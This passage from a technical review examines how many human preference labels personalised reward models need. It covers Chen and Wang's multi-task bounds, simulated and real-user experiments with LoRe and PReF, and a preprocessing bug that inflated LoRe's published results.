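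Wang and colleagues also prove that the mixture with the smallest ‖ν‖₁ needs at most k source tasks. With eight features, eight well-chosen people are enough to express a new person's preferences, no matter how many people are available. This is useful when each new source has a fixed cost, such as recruiting and training another group of annotators. Wang and colleagues show that, for the hardest target tasks, the proportional rule beats both alternatives with more than roughly k² source tasks, or 64 here.

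Chen and Wang apply the proportional rule to preference labels, but with a reserve. They divide half of the labels by relevance and the other half equally:

nₘ = N × (|νₘ| / (2‖ν‖₁) + 1/(2M))

Suppose 4 of 100 source people have exactly the target's preferences, and the other 96 care only about unrelated features. The coefficients are 0.25 for each of the four and zero for the rest, so M‖ν‖₂² = 100 × 4 × 0.0625 = 25, while ‖ν‖₁² = 1. By this measure, unequal sampling needs 1/25 as many source labels. The table shows three ways to divide 10,000 labels.

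| Rule | Labels per relevant source | Labels per other source | Sum of νₘ²/nₘ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 0.0025 |
| Half by relevance, half equal | 1,300 | 50 | 0.00019 |
| By relevance only | 2,500 | 0 | 0.0001 |

With the rule Chen and Wang use, the gain in this example is a factor of 13 rather than 25, because nearly half of the labels still go to irrelevant people. Their bound doesn't show this difference because it ignores constant factors. If all 100 people are equally relevant, with coefficients of 0.01, M‖ν‖₂² and ‖ν‖₁² both equal 1. Each person then supplies 100 labels under any of the rules, so there is no gain.

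### When the relevance is known

Algorithm 1 assumes that the developer already knows every νₘ. It has five steps:

1. Divide the N source labels with the formula above.
2. Fit the weights of all source tasks together. The fit makes the observed choices as probable as possible, with a small penalty on large weights, and all the weight lists have to lie in a common space of k dimensions.
3. Combine the fitted weights, using the known coefficients, to get an estimate of the target's weights.
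4. Form a confidence set of all weights close enough to that estimate. The set extends further in directions about which the labels revealed little.
5. Choose a policy, meaning a rule that picks an answer for each prompt. The chosen policy is the one with the highest average reward under the least favourable weights in the confidence set.

The last step is deliberately cautious. Suppose one answer has an estimated reward of 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 0.75, and another has an estimated reward of 0.75, with a range of 0.5 to 1. A greedy policy would pick the second answer, but a cautious one picks the first because its lowest plausible reward is higher.

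Zhu and colleagues show that, with n labels on a single task, the loss of their cautious policy shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). They also construct problems in which the greedy policy's expected loss is at least 0.1, however many labels are collected. The greedy policy can fail because an answer that rarely appears in the data can get a high score by chance. They suggest that the regularisation in InstructGPT's policy training can have a similar effect to their policy's caution.

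Ignoring constants and logarithms, Chen and Wang prove that Algorithm 1 succeeds with high probability when the number of source labels is

N = C* × ‖ν‖₁² × k(d + M) / ε²

Here ε is the allowed loss, the average reward of the best answers minus that of the answers the policy picks. The factor k(d + M) is the number of unknowns in the shared model, and ‖ν‖₁² reflects how much the mixture magnifies errors. The coverage coefficient, C*, is large when the labelled comparisons give little information about the directions of the best answers' embeddings.

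The proof first bounds the errors in all the source tasks together. The sum of each task's squared error times its number of labels is at most about k(d + M). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the squared error of the mixture is at most this total times the sum of νₘ²/nₘ, so the bound depends on how the labels are divided among the tasks.

The bound also depends on a constant that the formula does not show, which Chen and Wang call κ and which can grow exponentially with the range of rewards. It is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) that the permitted reward gaps allow, where p is the probability that one answer beats the other. With gaps of up to 1, κ is 5.1, but it reaches 101 if some answers win 99% of the time and about 1,000 if some win 99.9% of the time. Depending on the choice of E, κ enters either through C* or through C₁, which the simplified bound leaves out. The full factor applies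 only if nearly all the comparisons are that lopsided.

### When the relevance has to be estimated

Algorithm 1 can work without labels from the target task only because it is given the coefficients that relate the target task's weights to those of the other tasks. If a developer knows that Eve's weights are twice Anna's minus Ben's, the developer can compute them from Anna's and Ben's weights without asking Eve anything. Wang and colleagues describe a known-relevance comparison in their own paper as a "cheating" case, useful for explaining why a sampling rule is better but not for practical use.

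Algorithm 2 estimates the coefficients from labels, in two stages. The first stage finds out which source tasks are relevant:

1. Start from a guess about relevance, or treat all source tasks as equally relevant, and collect preliminary source labels accordingly.
2. Fit the source tasks' weights together, as in Algorithm 1.
3. Collect preliminary labels on the target task and fit its d weights from those labels alone.
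4. Find a mixture of the source weights that comes close to the target's weights. This step uses the Lasso, a method that adds a penalty proportional to ‖ν‖₁ and so tends to set the coefficients of unhelpful tasks to exactly zero.

The second stage uses those coefficients to train the final model:

1. Collect new source labels, divided according to the estimated relevance, and fit the source weights again.
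2. Collect new target labels and fit the target's weights, but only within the k-dimensional space that the source weights span.
3. Choose a policy cautiously, as in Algorithm 1.

The bound on second-stage source labels is the same as for Algorithm 1, C*‖ν‖₁²k(d + M)/ε². The target labels needed in the second stage are

n = C* × k / ε²

compared with C*d/ε² for a model trained on the target task alone.

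If k = 8, d = 4,096, M = 100, the allowed loss is 0.1, and C* and ‖ν‖₁ are both 1, the second stage needs 800 target labels, whereas a separate model needs 409,600. The method also needs about 3.4 million source labels, roughly eight times the separate model's total. This ratio is about the same as with regression.

These figures leave out the extra labels the first stage needs. Chen and Wang call these "just lower-order terms" because their number doesn't depend on ε, the allowed loss. As ε approaches zero, the second stage needs more and more labels, so the first stage's labels become a negligible share of the total.

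### How many labels the first stage takes

The formal version of the theorem, in the paper's appendix, gives the size of the first stage. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of preliminary target labels is at least

C_θ² × (M / ‖ν‖₁²) × d

The factor d appears because the third step of the first stage fits all d of the target's weights without using the shared features. C_θ measures how well the source tasks cover the shared features, and it is large if some direction is hard to express as a mixture of the source tasks. In Remark C.3, Chen and Wang point out that C_θ affects only the first stage, but they don't discuss the factor d next to it.

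It is possible to work out how small this number can be. C_θ has to be large enough to cover every shared direction, including the target's own. If all tasks have the same Fisher information and gaps between rewards are at most 1, it follows that the number of preliminary target labels is at least about

5 × (M‖ν‖₂² / ‖ν‖₁²) × d

where ‖ν‖₂² belongs to the mixture with the smallest sum of squares. The factor of 5 comes from the average of p(1 − p) times the squared gap, which is at most about 0.2. The ratio in brackets is the gain from unequal sampling. So the more source labels unequal sampling could save, the more target labels the first stage needs to identify the relevant sources.

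In the example with four relevant people out of 100, the ratio is 25, so the first stage needs at least 5 × 25 × 4,096 = 512,000 target labels. The second stage also needs a minimum of about d target labels, even when C*k/ε² is smaller. The table compares the totals for C* = 1.

| Allowed loss (ε) | Separate model | Second stage, simplified bound | Both stages, with minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 409,600 | 800 | 516,000 |
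| 0.05 | 1,638,400 | 3,200 | 516,000 |
| 0.01 | 40,960,000 | 80,000 | 592,000 |

At a loss of 0.1, the two-stage method needs more target labels than a separate model. At 0.05 it needs about a third as many, and at 0.01 about a seventieth. None of these is close to the 512-fold saving. The loss at which both methods need the same number of target labels depends on C*. If C* is 5, a separate model needs about 2 million labels at a loss of 0.1, and the two-stage method needs a quarter as many.

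The first stage also uses many source labels. If the developer starts by treating all 100 people as equally relevant, one term in the bound is at least 105 million, which is more than the about 84 million source labels that equal sampling without any relevance estimates would need to reach a loss of 0.1. Another term, which is needed to handle directions in which the embeddings hardly vary, is 55 billion or more. That term looks avoidable when gaps are at most 1, because p(1 − p) then varies so little that rough estimates of the weights are good enough.

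A developer can also skip the first stage. With equal numbers of labels from every source task, the second stage's procedure still finds the shared space, and the same argument appears to give the same bound on target labels. At a loss of 0.1, the target would then need about 4,100 labels because of the minimum, a hundredth as many as a separate model would need. Estimating relevance therefore reduces the number of source labels needed but increases the number of target labels. If source labels already exist and the new person's time is scarce, as in the case that makes sharing attractive, skipping the first stage is the better choice.

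These bounds are sufficient conditions, so a better proof or a slightly different algorithm might need far fewer labels. In the regression algorithm of Wang and colleagues, the first stage fits the target's weights within the features learned so far, and the extra target labels grow with k instead of d. The same change to Algorithm 2 seems natural, but Chen and Wang don't analyse it. Even with that change, the bounds could not be used to plan how many labels to collect. In Wang and colleagues' algorithm, the formula for first-stage source labels begins with a factor of 100,000 × Mk³ × d, which gives about 21 trillion labels for 100 source tasks and the same k and d. Constants like this make the proof work, and the theorems establish how the number of labels grows.

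The formal theorem also requires about d labels from every source task, relevant or not, so the 50 labels from each irrelevant person in the earlier example would be far too few. Reaching 4,096 labels per person through the reserve alone would require about 819,000 labels in total. Du and colleagues' theorem has the same problem when each source task is one person.

### Sharing without an exact common representation

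Chen and Wang assume that every task's weights lie exactly in a common k-dimensional space. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and allows rewards that aren't linear in a fixed embedding. Its method builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. The correction to a d₁ × d₂ matrix is the product of two thin matrices, with k columns in the first and k rows in the second. In this paper's version, all N people share the first matrix, and each person has their own second matrix.

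The bound on the number of labels per person is proportional to k(d₁/N + d₂). If d₁ and d₂ are both 4,096, k is 8 and there are 1,000 people, this factor is about 32,800, compared with 65,536 if each person has a separate low-rank correction and 16.8 million if each has a full one. Nearly all of the reduction comes from using low-rank corrections, and sharing one of the matrices roughly halves the factor. The personal part is still large because it has kd₂ numbers instead of k. If d₂ is 1, as for a linear score, the factor falls to 41, which matches the earlier count of unknowns per task for 1,000 people.

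The number of labels needed scales as these factors divided by a power of the allowed loss, ε. Liu and colleagues write 1/ε in their remark on sample complexity, but their theorem bounds the loss by a square root, which implies 1/ε², as in Chen and Wang's result.

Without the assumption of an exact shared representation, the bound includes an error that more labels don't remove. This error is proportional to the fourth root of the average squared size of what the best shared matrix misses in people's corrections. If that average is 0.01, the fourth root is 0.32, and even at 0.0001 it is still 0.1. The error is zero only if the exact shared structure exists. For any one person, the bound has an additional term that measures how badly the shared matrix fits that person, so the matrix can again fit well on average but serve some people poorly. The guarantee covers only the people whose labels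 were used to train the shared matrix, not new people, who are the focus of Chen and Wang's paper.

### From the theorem to a working method

It is also unclear how to carry out the joint fit that both of Chen and Wang's algorithms use. The weights must all lie in a common k-dimensional space, which makes the problem non-convex, so an algorithm that improves the fit step by step can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. The theorem assumes that the developer has found the best solution, but Chen and Wang give no procedure for finding it.

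For regression, Ding, Du and Fang (2026), in *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning…*, still describe the solvability of such problems as largely open. Their method runs ordinary gradient descent from a random starting point to get close to the best solution, then refines it in a second phase with an added penalty. The error is guaranteed to be of order kd divided by the total number of labels, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Their analysis uses squared error and Gaussian noise, so it doesn't cover choices between answers. It also requires at least d labels per source task.

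Chen and Wang's paper, first released in 2024 and revised in March 2025, contains no experiments or simulations. In the abstract, Chen and Wang call multi-task representation learning "a successful approach" to the shortage of human labels. As evidence, they cite work on language processing, such as BERT and GPT-3, in which models learned general features from large amounts of text. That work shows that features can transfer between language tasks, but not that people's preferences share a few features or that a developer can find the relevant source tasks with an affordable number of labels. In their conclusion, Chen and Wang leave tests with large language models to future work.

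## Experiments in which the true preferences are known

The theorems give the number of labels that suffices if tasks share a few features. The cleanest way to test a method built on that idea is with tasks made to share them. Researchers generate the labels with a program or another model, so they know the true preferences, pay almost nothing for labels and can check every prediction. In such tests, the number of labels needed fell by a factor of 20 with simulated robots and 25 with language models.

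### Choosing source tasks for images and drones

Chen and colleagues tested their rule for collecting more labels from relevant source tasks on images of handwritten digits, distorted in 16 ways, such as by blurring. Each task was to tell one digit from the other nine under one distortion, which makes 160 tasks. Each task was the target in turn, with 500 labels of its own for a linear model and 200 for a small neural network. The algorithm drew 30,000 to 40,000 source labels in four rounds, updating its estimate of each source's relevance as it went.

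The baseline also learned shared features, from about the same number of source labels divided equally among the tasks. Choosing the sources raised average accuracy by 1.1% with the linear model and 0.68% with the neural network, and did at least as well as the baseline on 136 and 133 of the 160 targets, respectively. When the target was to recognise a blurred 2, the algorithm concentrated on tasks about 2s with other distortions. But these are small gains in accuracy for a fixed number of labels, and the experiments did not show the theoretical saving in labels of up to a factor of M, which would be about 160 here.

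A follow-up study, *Active Representation Learning for General Task Space with Applications in Robotics* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023), did measure a saving. It describes each task by known numbers, such as wind speed, so that data from one wind speed also help with similar ones. On artificial data made to fit the theory, choosing sources with the target in mind required 32% to 39% as many source labels as passive sampling to reach the same error.

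In a pendulum simulator with varying wind, gravity and damping, the method cut prediction error by up to 20%. Passive sampling suffered from negative transfer in this simulator, meaning that data from unhelpful sources made predictions for the target worse. On recordings of real drone flights, error fell faster than with passive sampling, and the algorithm ranked flights by the same type of drone as the most relevant. The labels in all these experiments are measurements or digit classes, not preferences. The method saves source labels but doesn't reduce the number of labels a developer needs from a new person.

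### Preference labels for simulated robots

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, studied labels on the new task. They trained simulated robot arms on Meta-World, a collection of manipulation tasks such as opening a drawer or closing a window. Each label records which of two short clips of movement is better. A program wrote the labels by adding up the true reward over each clip and choosing the clip with the higher total, so they contained no noise.

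The tasks share initial weights instead of a fixed list of features. The method uses model-agnostic meta-learning to search for initial weights that a few training steps on a new task's labels can turn into a good reward model. Those steps can change all the weights, so the theorems about frozen features don't apply directly.

After pre-training on ten tasks, the method learned six new ones from 200 to 2,500 labels each, and the robots succeeded almost every time on nearly all of them. Hejna and Sadigh compared this with three alternatives:

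- PEBBLE, an earlier algorithm that learns each task from scratch, had originally used 20 times as many labels. With the smaller number it failed to learn useful behaviour.
- A robot trained directly on the true reward showed the best result one could expect. The new method matched it on every task except pressing a button.
- A third version began from the same pre-trained weights but did not return to them whenever new labels arrived. It generally beat PEBBLE and fell short of the full method.

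The factor of 20 therefore compares sharing with learning each task alone, and it doesn't count the labels used in pre-training. Pre-training used ten tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 labels per variation, or 1.5 million labels. The six new tasks together took 4,900 labels instead of 98,000, a saving of about 15,500 per task. At that rate, the method would need about 97 new tasks to save as many labels as pre-training used. This would matter if people, rather than a program, had to write the labels.

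Liu, Du and colleagues (*PEARL*, 2024) consider millions of source labels impractical in many settings. Their method transfers labels instead of a reward model. It matches clips from an old task with clips from a new one by comparing the distances between clips within each task, then copies the old labels to the new clips. The new task needs no labels of its own, but some of the copied labels are wrong, so the reward model also has to estimate how uncertain each reward is.

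Hejna and Sadigh also had people give the labels instead of the program. One expert trained the robot to close a window with a budget of 64 labels, which PEBBLE could not do. On a simpler reaching task, four users gave 48 labels per robot, and because the true reward was known, the researchers could count how many were correct. Performance suffered only when a user's accuracy was below 75%.

To save labels, the algorithm chose the clips on which the predictions of several copies of the reward model differed most. A simulated labeller can always pick the clip with the slightly higher reward, but in the trials these clips often looked identical to people. Hejna and Sadigh therefore had to let people skip questions and had to choose more of the questions at random.

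### How LoRe represents a user

For language models, *LoRe* (low-rank reward modeling; Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) treats each person as a task. In its experiments, the method starts from the frozen 4,096-number embeddings of an existing reward model. A matrix turns each embedding into k scores, which are the shared features. Each user has k nonnegative task weights that sum to one, so a user's reward is a weighted average of the k scores.

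LoRe fits the matrix and the weights of all source users together under the Bradley-Terry formula, counting each user equally, however many labels they gave. For a new user, it freezes the matrix and fits only that user's weights. Bose and colleagues choose k from values between 2 and 50 by testing on labels they set aside.

The restriction on the weights matters when people want opposite things. With a single feature, every user's weight must be one, so everyone gets the same reward. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) simulated users with opposing tastes. They found that LoRe scored 51% with one feature and 89% with two, because the second feature can point in the opposite direction to the first.

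A weighted average also cannot fall outside the range of the features it combines. In the earlier example, Eve's weights were twice Anna's minus Ben's. If LoRe's two features matched Anna's and Ben's rewards, no weighted average of them would describe Eve, although Chen and Wang's theorem covers her. But the restriction also limits how far a few unrepresentative labels can shift a new user's weights.

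### LoRe on simulated users

Bose and colleagues built their simulated users from PersonalLLM, a dataset of 10,402 prompts. Each prompt comes with answers from eight language models, and ten reward models have scored every answer. A simulated user is a random set of ten non-negative weights that sum to one, and the user's true reward is the weighted average of the ten scores. For each prompt, the user compares the answer they score highest with the one they score lowest.

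The researchers created 1,000 source users with 45 labels each and 1,000 new users with nine each. The table shows held-out accuracy for the new users, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| How much users differ | Existing reward model | One pooled reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most | 76.1% | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Moderately | 77.8% | 87.2% | 93.6% |
| Least | 83.7% | 93.1% | 96.1% |

The pooled model learns a single linear score from all the source users' labels, without regard to who gave them. LoRe makes about half as many errors as the pooled model when users differ most (6.7% instead of 13.6%). It also does nearly as well for new users as for source users, where it scores 94.3% with five times as many labels per person.

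Learning from these simulated users is easier than learning from people for several reasons. The simulated users have exactly the form that LoRe assumes, a weighted average of a few reward functions. Bose and colleagues also note that in the most diverse setting, each user aligns closely with one of the ten reward models. The sum of a user's squared weights measures this alignment. It is 1 if the user copies one reward model and 0.1 if they weigh all ten equally. The distribution that generates the weights implies an average of 0.99 in the most diverse setting. Even in the least diverse setting, which the paper calls "near uniform", the average is 0.55, about what two equally weighted reward models would give.

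In the setting with the largest gain, there are only ten types of user. Each new user has about 100 near-copies among the source users, who together supplied about 4,500 labels. LoRe only has to identify the new user's type. The result is therefore little evidence of how well LoRe would work for people who combine tastes in new ways.

The labels are also free of noise, since a simulated user always prefers the answer with the higher score. Identifying one of ten types takes 3.3 bits of information, and nine noise-free comparisons can provide up to nine bits. If a person picks the answer they prefer only 80% of the time, nine comparisons provide at most 2.5 bits, which is too little to identify the type with certainty. The simulated comparisons also pair the best of eight answers with the worst, which makes the choice clearer, whereas people often have to compare answers of similar quality.

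The experiment suggests that the theorems require more labels than necessary. Du and colleagues require more than d labels from every source task, and the experiment used 45, about a hundredth of that. With ten features, LoRe would have to fit 50,960 unknowns from 45,000 labels. It probably succeeds because the embeddings come from a model already trained to judge answers, so the useful directions are already prominent in them.

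Eldagla and colleagues obtained lower accuracies for LoRe than the published ones, and LoRe's designers told them that a bug in the released preprocessing code had affected the original results. The lower accuracies were measured on other data, so they don't show whether the bug affected the PersonalLLM figures.

Bose and colleagues also tested two other ways of personalising a reward model. VPL (variational preference learning) uses a neural network to summarise a user's labels as a list of numbers, and PAL (pluralistic alignment) places each user at a point and scores answers by their distance from it. In the most diverse setting, both scored 86.5% for new users, no better than the pooled model. In the moderate setting, VPL scored 93.9% for source users but only 84.1% for new ones. Bose and colleagues mostly kept each method's original settings, and tuning them for PersonalLLM might have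 narrowed the gap.

Later methods try to get more from a new user's few labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) criticizes LoRe and similar methods for estimating each new user's weights from scratch, without using what is known about people's usual preferences. It represents a user by a range of plausible weights and uses patterns from the whole population to narrow that range. It reports higher accuracy than LoRe on PersonalLLM and two other datasets. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes a simpler method that applies the meta-learning idea from the robot experiments to the weights alone, so that each new user begins from a learned starting point.

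### How PReF learns features and chooses questions

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduced PReF a month before LoRe appeared. Like LoRe, PReF models each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared features, but it allows negative weights. Its main additions are a way to make training more stable and a way to choose what to ask a new user.

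Training is unstable because the features and the weights multiply each other, which creates the non-convex problem for which Chen and Wang give no procedure. PReF deals with it in three steps:

1. Arrange the labels in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. Apply singular value decomposition, which approximates the table with k numbers for each user and k for each pair.
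2. Train a neural network to predict each pair's k numbers from the text of the prompt and answers, so that it can also handle new answers.
3. Adjust the network and the user weights together to make the observed choices more probable, with a penalty on large user weights.

Suppose half the users always choose the shorter answer and half always choose the longer one, and the table records a choice of the first answer as +1 and of the second as −1. The first step can then reproduce the whole table from a single pattern across the pairs, with a weight of +1 for one half of the users and −1 for the other. With more varied users, the decomposition finds the pattern that explains the most, then the one that explains most of what remains, and so on. Over ten training runs, results varied more when Shenfeld and colleagues left out either this step or the penalty. The procedure gives a good starting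 point but does not guarantee the best solution.

When a new user arrives, PReF freezes the features and looks for the question on which it predicts the user's choice with the least certainty. It keeps a k × k matrix that adds up p(1 − p)·xxᵀ over the questions asked so far, where x is now the difference between the two answers' features. This matrix is the Fisher information from Chen and Wang's theorem, computed with k features instead of d embedding numbers, plus a small constant from the penalty on large weights.

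For example, suppose there are two features, length and formality, and a user has answered five questions in which the answers differed by one unit of length. With p = 0.5 and a penalty constant of 0.25, the matrix entry for length is 5 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and the entry for formality is only 0.25. The uncertainty about another question is proportional to 1/√1.5, or 0.82, for length and 1/√0.25, or 2, for formality. PReF's next question would therefore be about formality, ideally comparing a very formal answer with a very informal one. Such contrasts should be easier for people to judge than the nearly identical clips in the robot experiments.

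With simulated users, 15 questions chosen in this way performed as well as more than 40 random ones, reducing the number of questions by a factor of about 2.7. This saving is in addition to any from shared features, and it applies to the new user's labels, which matter most.

### PReF on role-played users

Singular value decomposition needs many users to label the same pairs, and most preference datasets don't have that overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label two datasets.

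For the first, called Attributes, the researchers chose seven pairs of opposite traits, such as verbose and concise or formal and informal. Each simulated user prefers two traits from different pairs, which gives 84 combinations. For each user, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to prefer those two traits and had it judge answers to 100 prompts. They showed it each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the two judgments.

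The second dataset uses the profiles of about 1,500 PRISM participants, including their age, their stated values and what they want from a language model. The researchers selected 2,262 controversial prompts. For each prompt, they had a smaller model rewrite one answer to suit a randomly chosen participant. GPT-4o then read the profiles of 50 participants per prompt and predicted which version each would prefer. This produced about 110,000 labels, none of which records a participant's own choice.

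Shenfeld and colleagues compared the reward models by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks the preferred response above the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect model scores 100%. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF's AUC was 10% to 15% higher than a single pooled model's. PReF overtook the pooled model after about five answers.

They also used the rewards to produce personalised answers. On Attributes, a simulated judge preferred PReF's answers to those of the original model 77% of the time after five labels from the user and 85% after 20. VPL started slightly higher, at 78%, but stopped improving at 80%, and PAL reached only 61%. VPL did well here but failed to beat the pooled model for new users in two of the three PersonalLLM settings, so a ranking of methods from one simulation may not hold in another.

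Another comparison used no labels, only instructions that PRISM participants had written for how a language model should behave. Answers that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five labels. GPT-4o was again the judge, and its profile of each participant included the same instructions. Even so, a few written sentences gave a sizeable part of the benefit, so developers who want to save labels could try them first.

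### Separate models or one pooled model

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that PReF needs 25 times fewer labels than a separate reward model trained on one user's labels alone. The separate model starts from a general language model and learns nothing from the other users. It needed more than 500 labels to reach full performance, so a 25-fold reduction means about 20 labels with PReF. This is a weak baseline, because a developer who already had the other users' labels would use them.

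According to the caption of the paper's first figure, PReF needs up to 30 times fewer labels than "the standard RLHF approach". Elsewhere in the paper, standard RLHF means the pooled model, which uses no labels from the new user, so PReF cannot need fewer. PReF needs five to 20 more labels per person than a pooled model, but its predictions are better.

The same is true of LoRe, which Bose and colleagues compare with a pooled model rather than with separate models. They report the accuracy gain from nine labels, not the number of labels saved. The pooled model already captures most of what there is to learn. In the most diverse setting, it scores 86.4% and LoRe scores 93.3%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the pooled model accounts for 36 of LoRe's 43 percentage points above chance.

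A better test of label savings would start with the pooled model, adjust it using only the new user's labels with a strong penalty on large changes, and count how many labels it takes to match LoRe or PReF. Neither paper includes this baseline. The savings factor would almost certainly be smaller than 25, because the adjusted model would start near 86% instead of near 50%.

Even the separate models needed far fewer labels than the theory suggests. For a 4,096-number embedding, the earlier estimate for ordinary regression was about 41,000 labels, while Shenfeld and colleagues' separate model needed somewhat more than 500. The comparison is loose because the two figures refer to different models and measures of accuracy, but it fits Maurer and colleagues' point that sharing a representation saves less when the data vary in only a few directions.

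The label count should also include the source labels. Shenfeld and colleagues train on 80% of the users and 80% of the pairs, which comes to about 5,400 labels for Attributes and 70,000 for the PRISM profiles. If PReF saves 480 labels per new user relative to a separate model, the savings match the source labels after about 11 new users for Attributes and 150 for PRISM. PReF saves no labels relative to a pooled model trained on the same source labels, because the pooled model needs no labels from new users. Whether to use PReF instead of the pooled model then depends on whether better predictions are worth the extra questions.

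### Whose structure the methods find

The researchers built the shared structure into the Attributes data. When they asked GPT-4 to describe the directions that PReF had learned, it gave labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely match the traits they had started with. This is good evidence that PReF can recover a few shared features from choices alone.

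The data also make the source users diverse. Each trait belongs to 12 of the 84 users, so setting aside a fifth of the users at random will usually leave several source users with each trait. A new user therefore tends to be a new combination of traits that source users already have. Nobody in the simulation resembles Cara, who cares about something that no source user values, so the experiment doesn't test the case in which the theory predicts failure.

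The PRISM profiles look more realistic because they describe real people, but GPT-4o wrote all the labels. If it relies on a few stereotypes to guess what a young Canadian or a religious retiree would like, the labels will have a simple shared structure even if those people's preferences don't. PReF would find that structure, and its accuracy would be just as high as if the structure came from real preferences.

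How much this matters depends on how well a language model can stand in for a particular person. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier work in which labels from role-playing models correlated highly with human preferences. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) gives reason for doubt, because reward models trained to predict human ratings of personalised answers reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Strong AI judges did about as well. Part of the shortfall comes from the ratings, since trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other. They were also rating answers meant for someone else, who might have judged them differently.

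Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they had to rely on role-played users for many of their experiments, and they call for a large dataset in which many people label the same pairs. Until such a dataset exists, simulated users are most useful as a check on the method. If a method can recover preferences that researchers planted, a failure on human labels is harder to blame on the method alone. Eldagla and colleagues ran this check on their own variant of LoRe. It predicted planted preferences with 91% accuracy, compared with 52% for one reward shared by everyone, but they found no reliable benefit from personal weights in two datasets of real people's choices.

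## Experiments with preference labels from real people

The evidence from real people is weaker than the evidence from simulations, where a few labels from a new person were enough to improve predictions of that person's choices. Pooling many people's labels improves a reward model, but giving each person their own task weights has usually raised accuracy by two percentage points or less, and in the most thorough test it didn't raise accuracy at all. One study reports a much larger gain, but that result is in doubt because of an error in the study's data processing.

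### Datasets that record who gave each label

To test personal weights, researchers need several labels from each person and a record of who gave them. They have mostly used three datasets.

| Dataset | People | What they judged | Labels per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TLDR | 40 workers with at least 50 labels each | Two summaries of a Reddit post | About 4,000 |
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Replies from 21 language models in live conversations | Few |
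| Community Alignment | 15,000 people in five countries | Answers to the same prompt | Median of 225 in a sample of 200 people |

Each dataset has a drawback. Reddit TLDR has plenty of labels, but they come from only 40 people who were all doing the same job, so their tastes may vary less than the public's. PRISM has many more people, but each held their own conversations and no two judged the same replies. A difference between two participants' labels may therefore come from what they talked about rather than what they like. Community Alignment has many people and many labels from some of them, but the sample in the table includes only English-language users with at least 50 usable labels.

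### Published results for LoRe

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe, which fits a weighted average of shared features to each person, on the first two datasets. On Reddit TLDR, they used 20 workers as source tasks and the other 20 as new people, with 50 labels from each new worker. With 100 labels per source worker, LoRe predicted 66.2% of the new workers' choices and a single pooled model predicted 60.0%. With 150 labels per source worker, the scores were 66.7% and 64.3%. The pooled model, which has no personal weights, therefore closed more than half of the gap with 1,000 more source labels in total.

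The PRISM experiment divided 1,286 participants equally into source people and new people, with an average of just under four labels from each participant. LoRe scored 71.0% on new people, compared with 61.0% for the pooled model. Two other personalisation methods, VPL and PAL, did worse than the pooled model, at 58.2% and 59.0%.

The PRISM result is surprising because LoRe gained four times as much on PRISM, with four labels per person, as it did on Reddit TLDR with 50. PRISM's participants are more varied, which could explain some of the difference. But four yes-or-no choices contain at most four bits of information about a person, and less if the choices are noisy.

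### PReF's study with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues asked people to judge answers that PReF had chosen for them. They recruited 28 volunteers according to the main text, but 25 according to the appendix. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering.

Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF selected the first 15 comparisons and used the volunteer's choices to estimate their weights. In the other 15, one was GPT-4o's ordinary answer and the other was a personalised version of it. To personalise an answer, GPT-4o revised it many times, each time with randomly chosen traits, and PReF selected the revision with the highest predicted score for that volunteer. The volunteers didn't know that the two halves had different purposes.

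The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. The shared features were learned only from the simulated Attributes data, so features learned from GPT-4o's role-play were somewhat useful for predicting what real people like.

The study doesn't show how much of this success was due to personal weights. Every personalised answer was a revision selected from a large pool, and it was compared with an unrevised first attempt. If most of the volunteers liked engaging, confident answers, revisions selected with a single set of weights for everyone would also have won. A third group of answers, selected from the same pool with average weights, would have separated the two explanations.

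The results varied a lot between people. Some volunteers chose the personalised answer nearly every time, and others were close to indifferent. The width of the confidence interval fits this pattern. It was 9.6 percentage points on either side, but would have been about 4.5 if all 420 comparisons had been independent, with the same chance of winning. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the small set of traits didn't include what some volunteers cared about.

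### A formatting difference that gave away the label

In a 2026 reanalysis, Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's released code and found that it stored the preferred answer in each pair as plain text but the rejected one as a list. When the code converted the answers into input for the language model, the rejected one had brackets, quotation marks and commas around it. A reward model could identify the preferred answer from this punctuation alone, without learning anyone's preferences. Testing on held-out labels didn't expose the problem because the test pairs had the same flaw.

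In a replication by Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59% after they formatted both answers the same way. They also discarded 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns because they had no rejected answer. The corrected score is no better than the score of the existing reward model that supplies LoRe's embeddings. These figures seem to refer to PRISM, where the existing model scores 59.0% and where the researchers had to recompute the embeddings because of the error.

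LoRe's published accuracy was 71.0%, not 98%. Its designers have acknowledged that the bug affected their published accuracies, but neither paper explains how it led to that score. The pooled model's published score of 61.0% is also hard to explain, because that model is a linear score on the same embeddings and should have been able to detect the brackets too. It is therefore unclear how much the bug affected the published comparison, and the ten-point gain on PRISM is not good evidence for personal weights unless someone reproduces it on clean data.

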